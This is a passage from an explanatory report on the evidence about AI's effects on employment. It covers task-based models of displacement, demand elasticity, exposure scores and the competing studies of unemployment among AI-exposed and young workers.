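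But it is easy to invoke a J-curve for any disappointing technology, because productivity can stay flat in the early years whether or not the technology is useful. American productivity also hasn't obviously dipped. Money and Banking notes that output per hour began growing faster after 2023, too early for the boom in AI investment to have caused it. Other improvements could be hiding a dip, or there may not be one. The survey answers are better evidence for a J-curve than the productivity figures, because they show people doing the work that the theory requires.

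### Is AI a normal technology?

Slow diffusion is central to *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. Factory owners got little out of electric motors until they redesigned their factories around them. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI methods can improve quickly, but turning them into dependable products takes longer, and people and institutions take longer still to change how they work. They also expect much human work to become supervising AI, which resembles the checking tasks that Danish workers already report.

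The opposing view is that AI needs no new factories, because it runs on computers that firms already own, and an agent that can write software can do some of the integration work itself. Workers have taken up generative AI faster than any earlier technology, according to research that Humlum and Vestergaard cite, and about one in five now delegates work to it, according to Epoch AI. In 2023, businesses expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14 percent, according to a Bureau of Economic Analysis paper that TechInformed describes. Forecasts made in late 2025 were about right. In the latest Census survey, the share of firms using AI is 2.3 percentage points above what firms had predicted six months before, Lichtenberg reports.

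Adoption is fast and has recently beaten expectations, but the case for rapid change is weak on how much people gain from each hour of use. Bloomberg Law's *US Workers See AI-Induced Productivity Growth, Fed Survey Shows* (2025) reported in February that workers were 33 percent more productive in each hour they used generative AI. The figures for spring 2026 imply 34 percent. The models improved greatly in between, but most of the growth in labour saved came from more people using AI for more of their time. The evidence to mid-2026 supports Narayanan and Kapoor on the depth of AI use, but not on the speed at which people start using it.

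That could change quickly, and the change would show up in the time saved per hour of use. A worker who spends ten minutes instructing an agent and half an hour checking a day's worth of its output saves far more than 34 percent. This figure should rise steeply if agents are taking over whole tasks on a large scale. If it stays near a third while the number of users grows, people are still using AI mainly as an assistant.

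The share of work hours that AI assists is also informative. In a survey of economists that Money and Banking describes, expectations for the unemployment rate hardly differed between slow and rapid AI progress by 2030, but expectations for assisted hours differed sharply. Experts expect a share of roughly 18 percent by then. If the share keeps rising by as many percentage points a year as it has since the series began, it will reach only 12 or 13 percent by mid-2030. If it keeps growing at the same percentage rate, it will reach 20 to 25 percent. A few more quarters of data should start to show which path it is following. Assisted hours could become a misleading measure if delegation becomes common, because a worker who hands a whole task to AI spends less time with it. Comparing staff numbers at American firms before and after they adopt AI would provide the most direct evidence, but Money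 and Banking points out that nobody can yet link the Census Bureau's adoption data to firms' headcounts.

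## Why can employment hold up when AI takes over tasks?

AI already saves American workers time equal to the work of about 3.6 million people, but employers haven't cut nearly that many jobs. One reason is that AI takes over tasks, while employers hire people for whole jobs. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026) uses radiologists as its example. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or possibly ten. Ten years later, American regulators have cleared more than 500 AI products for medical imaging, and hospitals can't find enough radiologists.

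Radiologists do more than read scans. They also compare what they see with the patient's history, decide how urgent it is, explain it to other people and sign the report. (An ageing population needs more scans, too, so the shortage isn't evidence about AI alone.)

### Three effects on the demand for labour

The usual way to analyse this comes from *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019), which treats production as a collection of tasks, each done by either people or machines. When automation moves tasks from people to machines, the same output takes less labour. This is the *displacement effect*. Automation also makes output cheaper, so customers buy more of it or spend the savings on something else, which creates demand for people in the tasks machines haven't taken over. This is the *productivity effect*. The *reinstatement effect* comes from new tasks that people do better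 than machines. The internet took over much of the work of travel agents, as Smith notes, but it also created work for web designers.

A simple identity shows how the three combine:

total pay = output × labour's share of output

If workers receive 60 percent of the value of the economy's output and automation cuts that to 57 percent, output has to rise by 5.3 percent (60 ÷ 57 ≈ 1.053) to keep total pay the same. If the productivity effect raises output by less than that, demand for labour falls, unless new tasks push workers' share back up. This calculation covers total pay, not the number of jobs, so weaker demand for labour could also mean lower wages with the same number of jobs, which would not raise the unemployment rate.

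The effects take different amounts of time. Displacement can begin the day a firm starts using the software. The productivity effect comes only after the firm cuts its prices, customers spend what they save, and some other business hires people to serve them. New tasks probably take longest, because people have to work out what they are and learn to do them. If AI's effects arrived in that order, unemployment would rise at first and fall later.

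But this time some of the new work has come early. Danish employers already had people writing AI policies and checking AI output when Humlum and Vestergaard could find no loss of hours, and construction firms are hiring to build data centres that aren't running yet. Today's low unemployment may therefore be partly due to the order in which AI's effects are arriving. If so, it is a poor guide to whether AI will eventually create more work than it removes.

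The three effects need not cancel out, and all three were shifting against workers before generative AI existed. Acemoglu and Restrepo used industry data to estimate each effect. They attribute the slow employment growth of the three decades before 2019 to faster displacement (especially in manufacturing), weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth.

### How much more do customers buy?

The size of the productivity effect in an industry depends on the elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1 percent. Suppose AI lets each worker in an industry produce 20 percent more, and the price falls in step, to 1 ÷ 1.2 or 83.3 percent of what it was. If the elasticity is a constant *e*, then

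quantity sold = 1.2^*e* times the old quantity

employment = 1.2^*e* ÷ 1.2 = 1.2^(*e* − 1) times the old employment

| Elasticity of demand | Change in quantity sold | Change in employment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +9.5% | −8.7% |
| 1 | +20% | none |
| 1.5 | +31.5% | +9.5% |

The same technology cuts about 9 percent of the jobs in one industry and adds about 10 percent in another. In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, the economist Alex Imas gives a more extreme case. Ten workers each make one calculator a day, then a new method lets each make ten. If customers still want only ten calculators a day, nine workers lose their jobs.

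The calculation assumes that the price falls as far as output per worker rises, which is often wrong. Wages may be only half of an industry's costs. A 20 percent rise in output per worker then cuts total costs by 8.3 percent, and if the price falls by the same amount, employment *drops* by 5 percent even with an elasticity of 1.5. The elasticity would have to be about 2.1 just to keep employment level. A fee for the AI, or a firm with few competitors that keeps the savings as profit, makes things worse for the industry's workers in the same way. (The owners may spend or invest that profit somewhere else and create jobs there.)

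The elasticity of demand also changes over time. *Automation and jobs* (Bessen 2019) examines two centuries of data on American textiles, steel and cars. For a long time, jobs in these industries grew along with productivity because demand was highly elastic. Eventually customers had about as much as they wanted, and further productivity gains cut jobs. Employment therefore followed an upside-down U, a pattern that Bessen's *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* describes as quite general in manufacturing.

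It's hard to know where the industries now using AI are on that curve. Many people would probably buy more legal advice if it cost less, but a household needs only one tax return a year. Software seems to be on the rising side, since developers' share of employment has grown while AI has taken over more of the coding. That is weak evidence about elasticity, though, because some of those developers are building AI.

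A fall in employment in one industry needn't raise national unemployment. Customers who save money on tax preparation can spend it in restaurants, which then need more staff. Whether there are enough such jobs depends on total spending in the economy, which the Federal Reserve influences through interest rates.

The calculation also assumes that producing the extra output requires people. Smith reports that many in the technology industry expect AI to take over so many tasks that higher demand will only increase the demand for AI. For that to happen, AI would have to become able to do the parts of the work it can't do yet.

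### Bottlenecks, and when they stop protecting jobs

Suppose an accountant spends ten hours on each client, and AI takes over tasks that used to fill six of them, at no cost. The other four hours still need an accountant, who can now serve at most two and a half times as many clients:

1 ÷ (1 − 0.6) = 2.5

Output per accountant can't exceed 2.5 times the original, however fast or capable the AI becomes at its 60 percent of the work. If AI takes over 90 percent of the hours, the limit rises to ten times, and at 99 percent to a hundred times.

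People still have to do the remaining tasks, but fewer of them may be needed. If clients want no more accounting than before, four accountants can do what ten used to do. Under the elasticity formula, when output per worker rises 2.5-fold, employment falls by 37 percent with an elasticity of 0.5 and rises by 58 percent with an elasticity of 1.5. When AI does 90 percent of the work, employment falls by 68 percent with the lower elasticity and roughly triples with the higher one. The more of a job AI takes over, the more employment in that job depends on demand. The economist Joshua Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, raises this problem with Amodei's suggestion that people will expand the remaining 10 percent of their jobs. There may instead be less legal work to do, and fewer lawyers needed to do it.

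So far the accountant has used the freed time to take on more clients, but could also use it to do the remaining tasks better. Gans and Goldfarb (2026) call this the "focus" mechanism in *O-Ring Automation*. Their model builds on economist Michael Kremer's O-ring theory, named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In this theory, one bad step can ruin the whole product, so the qualities of the steps multiply instead of adding up.

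Suppose a job has five equally long tasks, and the value of its output is the product of the quality of each task. If the worker does every task at a quality of 1, the output is worth 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. AI then takes over three tasks at the same quality, and the worker spends two and a half times as long on each of the other two. If quality rises in proportion to time, the output is now worth 2.5 × 2.5 = 6.25. Even if the AI were only about 54 percent as good as the worker at each of its three tasks, the output would be worth as much as before.

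The assumption about time is generous, since a lawyer who spends two and a half times as long on a strategy rarely makes it two and a half times as good. But a smaller gain would still make the worker more valuable to the firm. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that the usual AI exposure scores, which add up the exposed tasks, overstate displacement in jobs where the tasks depend on each other.

This protection ends when AI can do the last essential task. Imas compares two firms that could each spend $10 million to automate one task. At the first firm, people still do 19 other tasks in the job, so the firm must keep paying them. At the second, this is the only task left, so automating it eliminates the entire wage bill and the firm has a much stronger reason to spend the money.

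Jobs may therefore disappear abruptly. Gans and Goldfarb show that firms can adopt automation in jumps even when the technology improves smoothly, because automating one task changes what the firm gains from automating the next. A worker's pay could rise for years while AI takes over more of the job, and then the job could disappear. This is also why Imas worries more about the roughly 3 million Americans who drive trucks than about management consultants. Consultants have higher exposure scores, but a long-haul driver's job is mostly driving.

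An employer may also be able to break up a job before AI can do all of it. Garicano, Li and Wu, in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, argue that AI's effect on an occupation depends on how hard it is to separate the tasks AI can do from the rest. A radiologist's tasks would be hard to separate if discussing a scan with the surgeon required having studied it. If the hospital could send the scan to a machine and have someone else talk to the surgeon, the radiologist's other tasks would do little to protect the job. Gans's *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (2026) describes how a top job can survive while the less expert job that included the automated task disappears.

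The amount of human work can also drop quickly when AI becomes able to carry out several steps in a row, which Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) call a chain in *Chaining tasks, redefining work*. If a person has to check each step of a five-step sequence, five checks remain, but if AI can be trusted with the whole sequence, one check at the end may be enough. In their model, steady improvement in AI can therefore produce sudden gains in productivity.

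Few American jobs seem to have reached any of these points. Money and Banking cites a study by Simon and colleagues, which found that AI has mostly changed what people do within their jobs instead of moving them between occupations. That fits the task model well, but the data would look the same if a sudden change were coming soon.

### Which tasks does AI take?

Bottlenecks help explain how an occupation survives, but its jobs may get better or worse. The economists David Autor and Neil Thompson argue that the outcome depends on whether automation removes the harder or the easier part of the work. In *Expertise* (2025), they define expert tasks as those that need specialised knowledge and training. Expertise raises pay and keeps people who lack it out of the occupation.

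They compare two occupations that computers transformed between 1980 and 2018. Bookkeepers and accounting clerks lost routine tasks such as recording transactions, which were the *less* expert part of their work, and kept the problem-solving. Stock and inventory clerks lost the *more* expert part of theirs, such as working out prices, and kept the counting and stocking. The pay figures are adjusted for inflation:

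| | Workers, 1980 | Workers, 2018 | Hourly pay, 1980 | Hourly pay, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Employment of accounting clerks fell by 31 percent, while their pay rose by 39 percent. The number of inventory clerks nearly tripled, and their pay fell by 13 percent. Autor and Thompson argue that accounting clerks lost their easy tasks, so fewer people were qualified for the job, while inventory clerks lost their hard tasks, so many more people could do it.

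Two occupations are weak evidence of a general pattern, and the growth of online shopping may have created many of the inventory jobs. But Autor and Thompson found the same pattern across 303 occupations. They compared government descriptions of each occupation's tasks from 1977 and 2018, and rated a task as more expert if its description used rare words from a particular field. Occupations that lost expert tasks tended to gain workers and fall in pay relative to others, while those that lost inexpert tasks tended to lose workers and rise in pay.

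The *number* of tasks has a separate effect. Occupations that lost tasks overall tended to shrink, so an occupation that loses expert tasks may not grow if AI also takes away most of its work. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that accounting clerks could also have declined because each clerk became so productive that employers needed fewer of them. They rule this out in their model by assuming an elasticity of demand above 1.

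If AI removes expert tasks from a job, employment could hold up while pay falls. A translator who now corrects machine translations may have plenty of work, but at a lower rate because more people can do the correcting.

### What happened at firms that adopted AI?

*Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed American evidence on these effects. It uses résumés and job advertisements from 2010 to 2023 to identify the employees who built AI systems at each firm, what those systems did, and which of their colleagues' tasks were similar. When a firm developed AI for a task, it became less likely to ask for the related skills in its advertisements, so AI does appear to replace labour in individual tasks.

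AI's effect on an occupation depends on whether it can do nearly all of the tasks involved or is concentrated in a few. Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) contrast automatic telephone exchanges, which took over nearly everything an operator did, with a tool that files an academic economist's expense reports. The economist can spend the time saved on research, whereas the operator had little other work to turn to.

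Hampole and colleagues measured how exposed an occupation's tasks were to AI on average, and how concentrated that exposure was in a few of them. An increase of one standard deviation in average exposure cut an occupation's share of employment within the firm by about 14.5 percent over five years, while an increase of one standard deviation in concentration raised it by about 7.5 percent.

Firms that adopted AI grew faster. This could mean that successful firms are more likely to adopt it, so the researchers looked at where each firm had traditionally recruited. If a firm's usual universities began producing more AI graduates, AI became cheaper for that firm to adopt, for reasons that had little to do with how well its business was doing. Adoption for this reason still increased revenue, profits and employment.

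Growth at firms that adopt AI made up for most of the employment losses in exposed occupations. Within firms, employment in the highly exposed occupations near the top of the pay scale fell by about 3.1 percent relative to the least exposed. But exposed occupations are more common at the firms that adopt AI and grow. When Hampole and colleagues included that growth, the highly paid occupations slightly increased their share of total employment. Business, financial and engineering occupations still lost nearly 2 percent of their employment share over five years. Some occupations with hardly any exposure, such as food preparation, also lost share because their employers rarely adopted AI and grew more slowly.

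These results explain how AI can replace labour in many tasks without a visible effect on total employment, but they are weaker evidence that it creates enough jobs. The study compares firms and occupations with each other. A firm that adopts AI and grows by taking customers from its rivals adds jobs that the rivals lose, and shares of employment can't show whether total employment has risen or fallen.

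The data also end in 2023, so they mostly cover older kinds of AI that firms built for particular purposes. Hampole and colleagues expect the same forces to apply to generative AI, but the balance between them could be different. A chatbot that helps with almost every task in an office job is more like the telephone exchange than the expense-report tool. If all the firms in an industry buy the same AI at the same time, none gains much advantage over the others.

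### How many jobs does building AI create?

Building the data centres that AI needs also creates jobs. Lichtenberg reports that Goldman Sachs economists estimate that construction employment exposed to data centres has grown by 319,000 since 2022 relative to the broader trend in construction. In June the bank's figure was 212,000, which implies an increase of about 18,000 a month since then. That is more than the 10,000 to 15,000 jobs a month that the bank estimates were being lost to AI in mid-2026.

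The estimate of 319,000 people working on data centres is the difference between actual employment in the relevant parts of construction and what it would have been if they had followed the trend. Suppose those parts employed 3 million people in 2022 and grew by 15 percent while the trend was 5 percent. The extra 10 percentage points would equal 300,000 jobs. Hiring by an electrical contractor for a new chip factory could also add to the total. A slump in house building could raise it too, by lowering the trend, even if data-centre builders hired nobody.

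If all 319,000 people would otherwise be unemployed, the unemployment rate would be 4.2 percent instead of 4.0. The true effect is probably smaller, because many of them would have found other work. So data-centre construction can't be the main reason unemployment is low, although it helps when other hiring is weak. In November, specialist trade contractors working on non-residential buildings added 8,800 jobs, and makers of metal products, computers and electronics added 6,500. Without those gains, total payrolls would have fallen by about 21,000 instead of 6,000. Not all of those jobs came from AI, but Ariane Curtis of the research firm Capital Economics described the data-centre build-out as the one continuing "bright spot" in the jobs report.

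The construction figure leaves out factory jobs and the jobs supported by what builders and engineers spend. Total spending is a better measure of this wider effect. According to Money and Banking, AI-related investment was contributing about one percentage point to annual economic growth by early 2026, just short of the peak during the technology boom of 1999. This measure covers all information-processing equipment, software, and research and development, so it includes ordinary office laptops and drug research. It also counts imported chips as investment, but national accountants subtract them again as imports because they were made abroad.

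Investment has to keep rising to keep adding to growth. Lichtenberg reports that American investment in AI hardware is now $697 billion above its 2022 level, an increase equal to 2.1 percent of the economy's output. If investment stayed at this level, it would add nothing to next year's growth, even though the firms involved would be as busy as before. If it fell halfway back to its 2022 level within a year, it would subtract about one percentage point from growth, though lower imports would offset part of the loss.

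Construction jobs similarly depend on new projects, because the work ends when the building is finished. Shares in AI companies fell sharply in autumn 2026, which could make new data centres harder to finance, particularly for developers that rely on borrowing or selling shares. Work already under way can continue for some time, and the November figures showed no drop in hiring by the relevant contractors.

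If developers started no new sites and the existing work ran out evenly over two years, about 13,000 construction jobs would disappear each month. If those workers took an average of 3.3 months to find new jobs, this would add only 0.03 percentage points to the unemployment rate. A general fall in AI investment would do more damage, because it would also reduce spending in the rest of the economy. The boom of the 1990s ended after technology shares fell in 2000, and a recession began in March 2001.

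## Do workers in AI-exposed occupations have higher unemployment?

The boom in data-centre construction can hide AI job losses in the national unemployment rate, which tariffs and interest rates also affect. To isolate AI's effect, economists compare workers in occupations that AI could change a lot with workers in occupations it could hardly change. The more exposed workers have lower unemployment. But their unemployment was already lower before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and they are better educated and better paid, so the difference isn't evidence of AI's effect.

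Economists disagree about whether unemployment has *risen* more among exposed workers than among other people since then. Several prominent studies found no clear sign that it has. *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026), a November study from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, found that it has, because exposed workers were taking longer to find new jobs.

Researchers usually test this by giving each occupation an AI exposure score and matching the scores to people in the household survey. Interviewers ask employed people about their current occupation and unemployed people about their last one, so both can get a score. As in the Danish study of chatbots, the researchers then subtract the change in other workers' unemployment rate from the change in exposed workers' rate. The difference is AI's effect only if nothing else has affected exposed workers and other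 workers differently since late 2022.

### How researchers score an occupation

Many studies use exposure ratings that Tyna Eloundou and colleagues published in 2023. They started from O*NET, the Labor Department's catalogue of occupations and their tasks, and asked whether a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) could at least halve the time each task takes. A task gets 1 if the model could do this alone, 0.5 if it would need additional software, and 0 otherwise. An occupation's score is the average of its task scores. Human raters scored the tasks first, then GPT-4 did, with similar results.

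Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic (2026) combined these ratings with data on how people use the company's Claude models. Their measure, "observed exposure", counts a task only if AI could speed it up and it appears often enough in work-related use of Claude. A task gets full weight if Claude does it automatically and half weight if a person works on it with Claude.

An invented insurance clerk with four tasks shows how far apart the two scores can be:

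| Task | Share of time | Could AI speed it up? | Do people use Claude for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entering claims data | 30% | 1 | 1 (automatically) |
| Writing to customers | 20% | 1 | 0.5 (with a person) |
| Checking policies in the firm's database | 30% | 0.5 | 0 |
| Inspecting damaged property | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| **Score, weighted by time** | | **65%** | **40%** |

The gap between what AI could do and what it is used for is often larger in real occupations. AI could speed up 94 percent of the work in computer and mathematical jobs, but Massenkoff and McCrory found that Claude covered only 33 percent. Computer programmers had the highest observed exposure, at 75 percent. About 30 percent of American workers, including cooks, lifeguards and motorcycle mechanics, had no observed exposure.

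Who counts as exposed depends heavily on the score used. In *AI and Coder Employment*, Crane and Soto (2026), two economists at the Federal Reserve Board, compared roughly the top fifth of workers by Eloundou's ratings with the top fifth by an earlier measure of Claude use. Only about half the workers in each group were also in the other. That is nearly three times the overlap expected by chance, but two studies of "highly exposed workers" may still cover quite different people.

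Both measures have limitations. Eloundou's ratings predate the public release of GPT-4, and the GPT-4 model used in the scoring was trained on data ending in September 2021. The Claude data are newer, but they exclude work that people do with other companies' AI. Neither score shows whether employers will cut staff if work gets faster.

In *AI exposure predicts unemployment risk*, Frank, Ahn and Moro (2025) tested AI exposure scores against state unemployment-insurance records from 2010 to 2020. Individual scores predicted unemployment in different occupations poorly, and combining several worked better, which suggests that no single score deserves much confidence. The data end before ChatGPT's release, so they can't show which score best captures the effects of today's AI.

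### Studies that found no clear rise

*AI and Jobs*, an August 2025 study by Eckhardt and Goldschlag for the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, divided occupations into five groups by AI exposure. Its main exposure score came from a survey in which about 2,000 online gig workers judged how AI applications, such as image recognition, relate to the abilities that jobs require. Between 2022 and early 2025, the unemployment rate rose by 0.30 percentage points in the most exposed group and by 0.94 points in the least exposed. The rise was therefore 0.64 points smaller in the most exposed group, the opposite of what one would expect if AI were putting exposed workers out of work.

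Eckhardt and Goldschlag also checked whether exposed workers were leaving the labour force instead. The share who had left a year later was lowest in the most exposed group and had been roughly flat since 2022. Exposed workers were also not moving to less exposed occupations more often than before.

The researchers repeated the unemployment test with four other exposure scores and got broadly similar results. But with two of the scores, including the GPT-4 version of Eloundou's ratings, unemployment rose 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points more among the most exposed workers than among everyone else between 2022–23 and 2024–25.

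Massenkoff and McCrory of Anthropic repeated the test in March 2026, comparing the quarter of workers with the highest observed exposure to the 30 percent with none. Unemployment had risen slightly more in the exposed group, but the difference was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Anthropic has an interest in the answer, but the unemployment data are public and the result is close to what others had found.

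Their test could detect a relative rise of about one percentage point. A rise that large among a quarter of the workforce would add about 0.25 points to the national rate, or roughly 430,000 unemployed people. Goldman's slow scenario, with a job search of 3.3 months, would raise the national rate by almost the same amount. Even if all of that displacement occurred in the most exposed quarter, the test would only just detect it.

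The test should detect a much larger shock, such as a doubling of the exposed group's unemployment rate from about 3 percent. The national rate doubled in the recession of 2007–2009. If everyone in the most exposed tenth of the workforce lost their job, the exposed group's rate would reach 43 percent and the national rate 13 percent.

If AI were eliminating many office jobs, those jobs should make up a shrinking share of employment. The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, checked for this by tracking the shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure to AI. *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse—for now*, published by Brookings in October 2025, reports that these shares stayed steady over the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. Unemployed people hadn't increasingly come from exposed jobs either.

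The Yale team also compared those 33 months with similar periods after the arrival of computers and the internet. The mix of occupations had changed slightly faster this time, but the faster change began before ChatGPT's release, so AI may not have caused it. AI could still have a larger effect later, since computers took decades to have their full effect on work.

The researchers acknowledge that their method could miss a small effect of AI on jobs, though not a large one. They have kept updating the analysis, and on 14 October 2026 they again found no connection between their measures of AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

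### Signs of trouble in exposed occupations

*Is AI Contributing to Rising Unemployment?* (Ozkan and Sullivan, 2025), the best-known study with contrary evidence, appeared in the same month as Eckhardt and Goldschlag's. It compared both AI exposure and actual AI adoption with changes in unemployment across occupations. Fortune (2025) reports a correlation coefficient of 0.57 for 2022 to 2025, where 0 would mean no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. In computer and mathematical jobs, which had exposure of about 80 percent, the unemployment rate rose by 1.2 percentage points, according to the magazine *Reason* (2025).

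A correlation of 0.57 means that exposure or adoption can account statistically for about a third of the differences between occupations, not that AI caused a third of the rise in unemployment. Computer and mathematical occupations employ only 3.4 percent of American workers, so a 1.2-point rise in their unemployment rate adds just 0.04 points to the national rate. The technology industry had also hired heavily during the pandemic and was cutting back by 2023. Ozkan and Sullivan warned that they had found a correlation, not a cause (CFO Brew, 2025).

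Crane and Soto dealt with part of that problem in their study of coders, whom they define as people in occupations where programming is an important skill. Coders make up about 3.7 percent of the workforce. Coder employment grew by about 4.9 percent a year before ChatGPT and about 1 percent a year afterwards. Some of the slowdown could have come from trouble in the industries that employ coders, so Crane and Soto calculated how many coders there would have been if coders' share of each industry's workforce had stayed the same.

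Suppose a bank has 100,000 employees, of whom 10,000 are coders. If it grows to 110,000 employees and the proportion stays the same, it should have 11,000 coders. If it has only 10,500, something specific to coding explains the missing 500, since the bank is growing. Crane and Soto applied this method to the whole economy and found that something specific to coders had lowered coders' employment growth by about 3 percentage points a year.

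AI is an obvious possible cause of the slowdown in coder employment, but the method can't rule out others. Firms that hired too many coders in 2021 might have stopped expanding their coding teams while still adding other staff. Total coder employment was also still fairly close to its pre-pandemic trend, although the slowdown remained when the researchers excluded the pandemic period.

Three percent of about 6 million coders is 180,000 jobs a year. If every missing job left one person unemployed for a year, the national unemployment rate would be about 0.1 percentage points higher. The real effect is probably smaller, because employers never created most of these jobs, and many of the people who would have filled them are doing something else.

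Kaymak's study provides more direct evidence that unemployment has risen more in AI-exposed occupations than in others since late 2022, especially among young workers. Exposed workers aren't losing or leaving their jobs faster than before, but those who become unemployed take longer to find work. Mei's Goldman study of displaced workers also found that people who lost exposed jobs searched longer for new ones.

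Kaymak's result is easier to reconcile with Anthropic's than it looks. In the flow model, a group has an unemployment rate of 3 percent if 0.93 percent of its workers lose their jobs each month and 30 percent of its unemployed find one. If the job-finding rate falls by a tenth, to 27 percent, unemployment rises to 3.3 percent, and that 0.3-point increase is well below what the Anthropic test could detect. The job-finding rate would have to fall by about a quarter to raise unemployment by a full point. Finding work can therefore become noticeably harder for unemployed accountants or programmers without a clear rise in the unemployment rate.

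*Aggregate or Structural?*, a Richmond Fed analysis by Borovičková and Macaluso (2026), found that the job-finding rate had fallen most among people with a strong attachment to the labour force who were in highly exposed occupations. But that group is small, and less exposed workers accounted for about half of the total decline since mid-2023. The economists concluded that AI exposure was an important factor but not the dominant one.

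Benefit claims in California also suggest that any harm from AI is limited to particular groups. California Policy Lab (2026) found no link between AI exposure and unemployment-insurance claims statewide. But claims by college-educated workers in highly exposed occupations rose after ChatGPT's release and were still elevated in May 2026. Claims by exposed workers also rose sharply in the San Francisco Bay Area. These increases would be expected if AI were starting to replace the workers closest to it, but layoffs at technology companies for other reasons would produce a similar pattern.

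### Can gains offset the losses?

Exposed occupations as a group could also show little change because AI creates work in some of them while removing it from others. Bloomberg Tax reported that employment in 18 occupations that the Bureau of Labor Statistics considers exposed to AI, which total about 10 million jobs, fell by 0.2 percent in the year to May 2025, while overall employment grew by 0.8 percent (*US Is Starting to See Heavy Job Losses*, 2026). Customer service representatives were among those with heavy losses, but the number of medical secretaries and assistants grew quickly.

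Industry-wide growth could have the same effect. In ProMarket in 2026, Makridis and Johnston compared the same industries across different states, using administrative data from 2017 to 2024 that cover more than 95 percent of American employers. The oil industry in Texas, for example, employs a different mix of programmers and other staff than the oil industry in Oklahoma, so its exposure to AI may differ. Where exposure was one standard deviation higher, employment was 3.9 percent higher by 2024 and output about 10 percent higher.

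The job gains came where AI helps people do their work. Employment rose by about 4 percent with this kind of exposure, but exposure to AI that can work independently had no significant effect on employment and slightly reduced total wages. A customer service department could therefore be losing jobs while its industry was growing.

The timing is a problem for this account because the gains began in 2021, before ChatGPT was released. Makridis and Johnston attribute the early start to business tools such as GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, but few workers were using such tools in 2021. The shift to remote work and online business during the pandemic may have helped the same industries, in which case the study's estimates include growth that AI did not cause.

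If the gains are real, they may also be harder to achieve now. Makridis and Johnston found them mainly in states where workers had changed jobs often before AI arrived. In states with low turnover, the effect on employment was close to zero. Growing firms need workers to hire, and fewer people are changing jobs in today's low-hire, low-fire market.

### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement arises because the test compares changes in percentage points. Exposed workers start with lower unemployment, so an ordinary slowdown adds fewer points to their rate. Suppose unemployment is 3 percent among exposed workers and 5 percent among others, and a weak economy raises both by a fifth. The rates become 3.6 and 6 percent. The exposed workers' rate has risen by 0.4 points less, as if AI had protected them. If AI had also added 0.4 points to their unemployment, the test would show no effect.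 Comparing proportional changes avoids this problem, but nobody can tell which comparison is right without knowing what would have happened in the absence of AI.

Unemployment among the least exposed workers, the comparison group, can also change for reasons unrelated to AI. Cooks and bartenders have little AI exposure, and their unemployment jumped in 2020 when restaurants closed. In 2022 employers were competing to rehire them. If hiring later returned to normal, unemployment among the least exposed workers would have risen, which could explain some of the large increase that Eckhardt and Goldschlag found.

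AI may also put people in less exposed jobs out of work. Eckhardt and Goldschlag describe a firm with one highly skilled employee and two less skilled ones. AI takes over a third of the skilled employee's tasks, so the firm gives that person some of the less skilled employees' work and lays one of them off. In the standard test, this would appear as a rise in unemployment among unexposed workers, making exposed workers look better off by comparison.

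Errors in the scores also hide real effects. If only half of a group labeled as exposed really is, and AI raises unemployment by one percentage point in that half, the group's average rises by only half a point. This risk is serious because two leading scores disagree about half of the top group.

Using ChatGPT's release as the starting point is also a problem because the Federal Reserve had begun raising interest rates eight months earlier, in March 2022, which hurt technology companies that depended on cheap borrowing. *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning*, a review from Brookings, describes a study in which job advertisements fell more in exposed occupations, but the decline began in 2022, before ChatGPT was available. AI could have caused the early part of that decline only if employers anticipated ChatGPT, which seems unlikely.

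Data on which firms use AI help to separate its effect from such coincidences. Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026), in *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, compared Danish firms that first used AI in 2023 with firms that didn't, measuring each firm's employment against its own earlier path. By late 2025, employment at the adopters had fallen 11 percent relative to the other firms. The whole gap came from adopters with fewer than 100 full-time staff, which reduced hiring rather than laying people off. These small adopters employ too few people to affect Denmark's total employment.

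AI-exposed industries in Denmark were also losing jobs, but Bonin and colleagues attribute only about a quarter of that loss to AI adoption. Blaming AI for the whole decline because these industries were exposed would overstate its effect about fourfold. The firm-level losses also exceed what Humlum and Vestergaard found at Danish workplaces, perhaps because the newer data cover another year and focus on early adopters.

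The standard test also cannot classify people who have never had a job. The household survey records an unemployed programmer under programming, but a graduate looking for a first programming job has no previous occupation and is left out of the comparison. The Dallas Fed estimates that reduced opportunities for young people in exposed occupations explain at most 0.1 percentage points of aggregate unemployment. Fairlie and Wu (2026) avoided the classification problem in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* by looking at all recent graduates, whatever their occupation, and found no significant relative rise in their unemployment in the summer of 2026.

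## Are young workers being hired less because of AI?

Since late 2022, American employers' hiring of young people has been weaker in AI-exposed occupations than in others. AI is probably part of the reason, but several other things changed at about the same time, and nobody has fully separated their effects from AI's.

The household survey records no occupation for a graduate who never got a first job, but payroll records can still show that fewer graduates were hired. If a bank hires eight new analysts instead of ten, its payroll has two fewer people, whatever those two are doing instead. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used records from ADP, which handles payroll for firms that together employ more than 26 million American workers. The study's August 2026 version found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI was 19 percent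 lower than if it had kept pace with employment of people the same age in less exposed occupations.

### Where the 19 percent comes from

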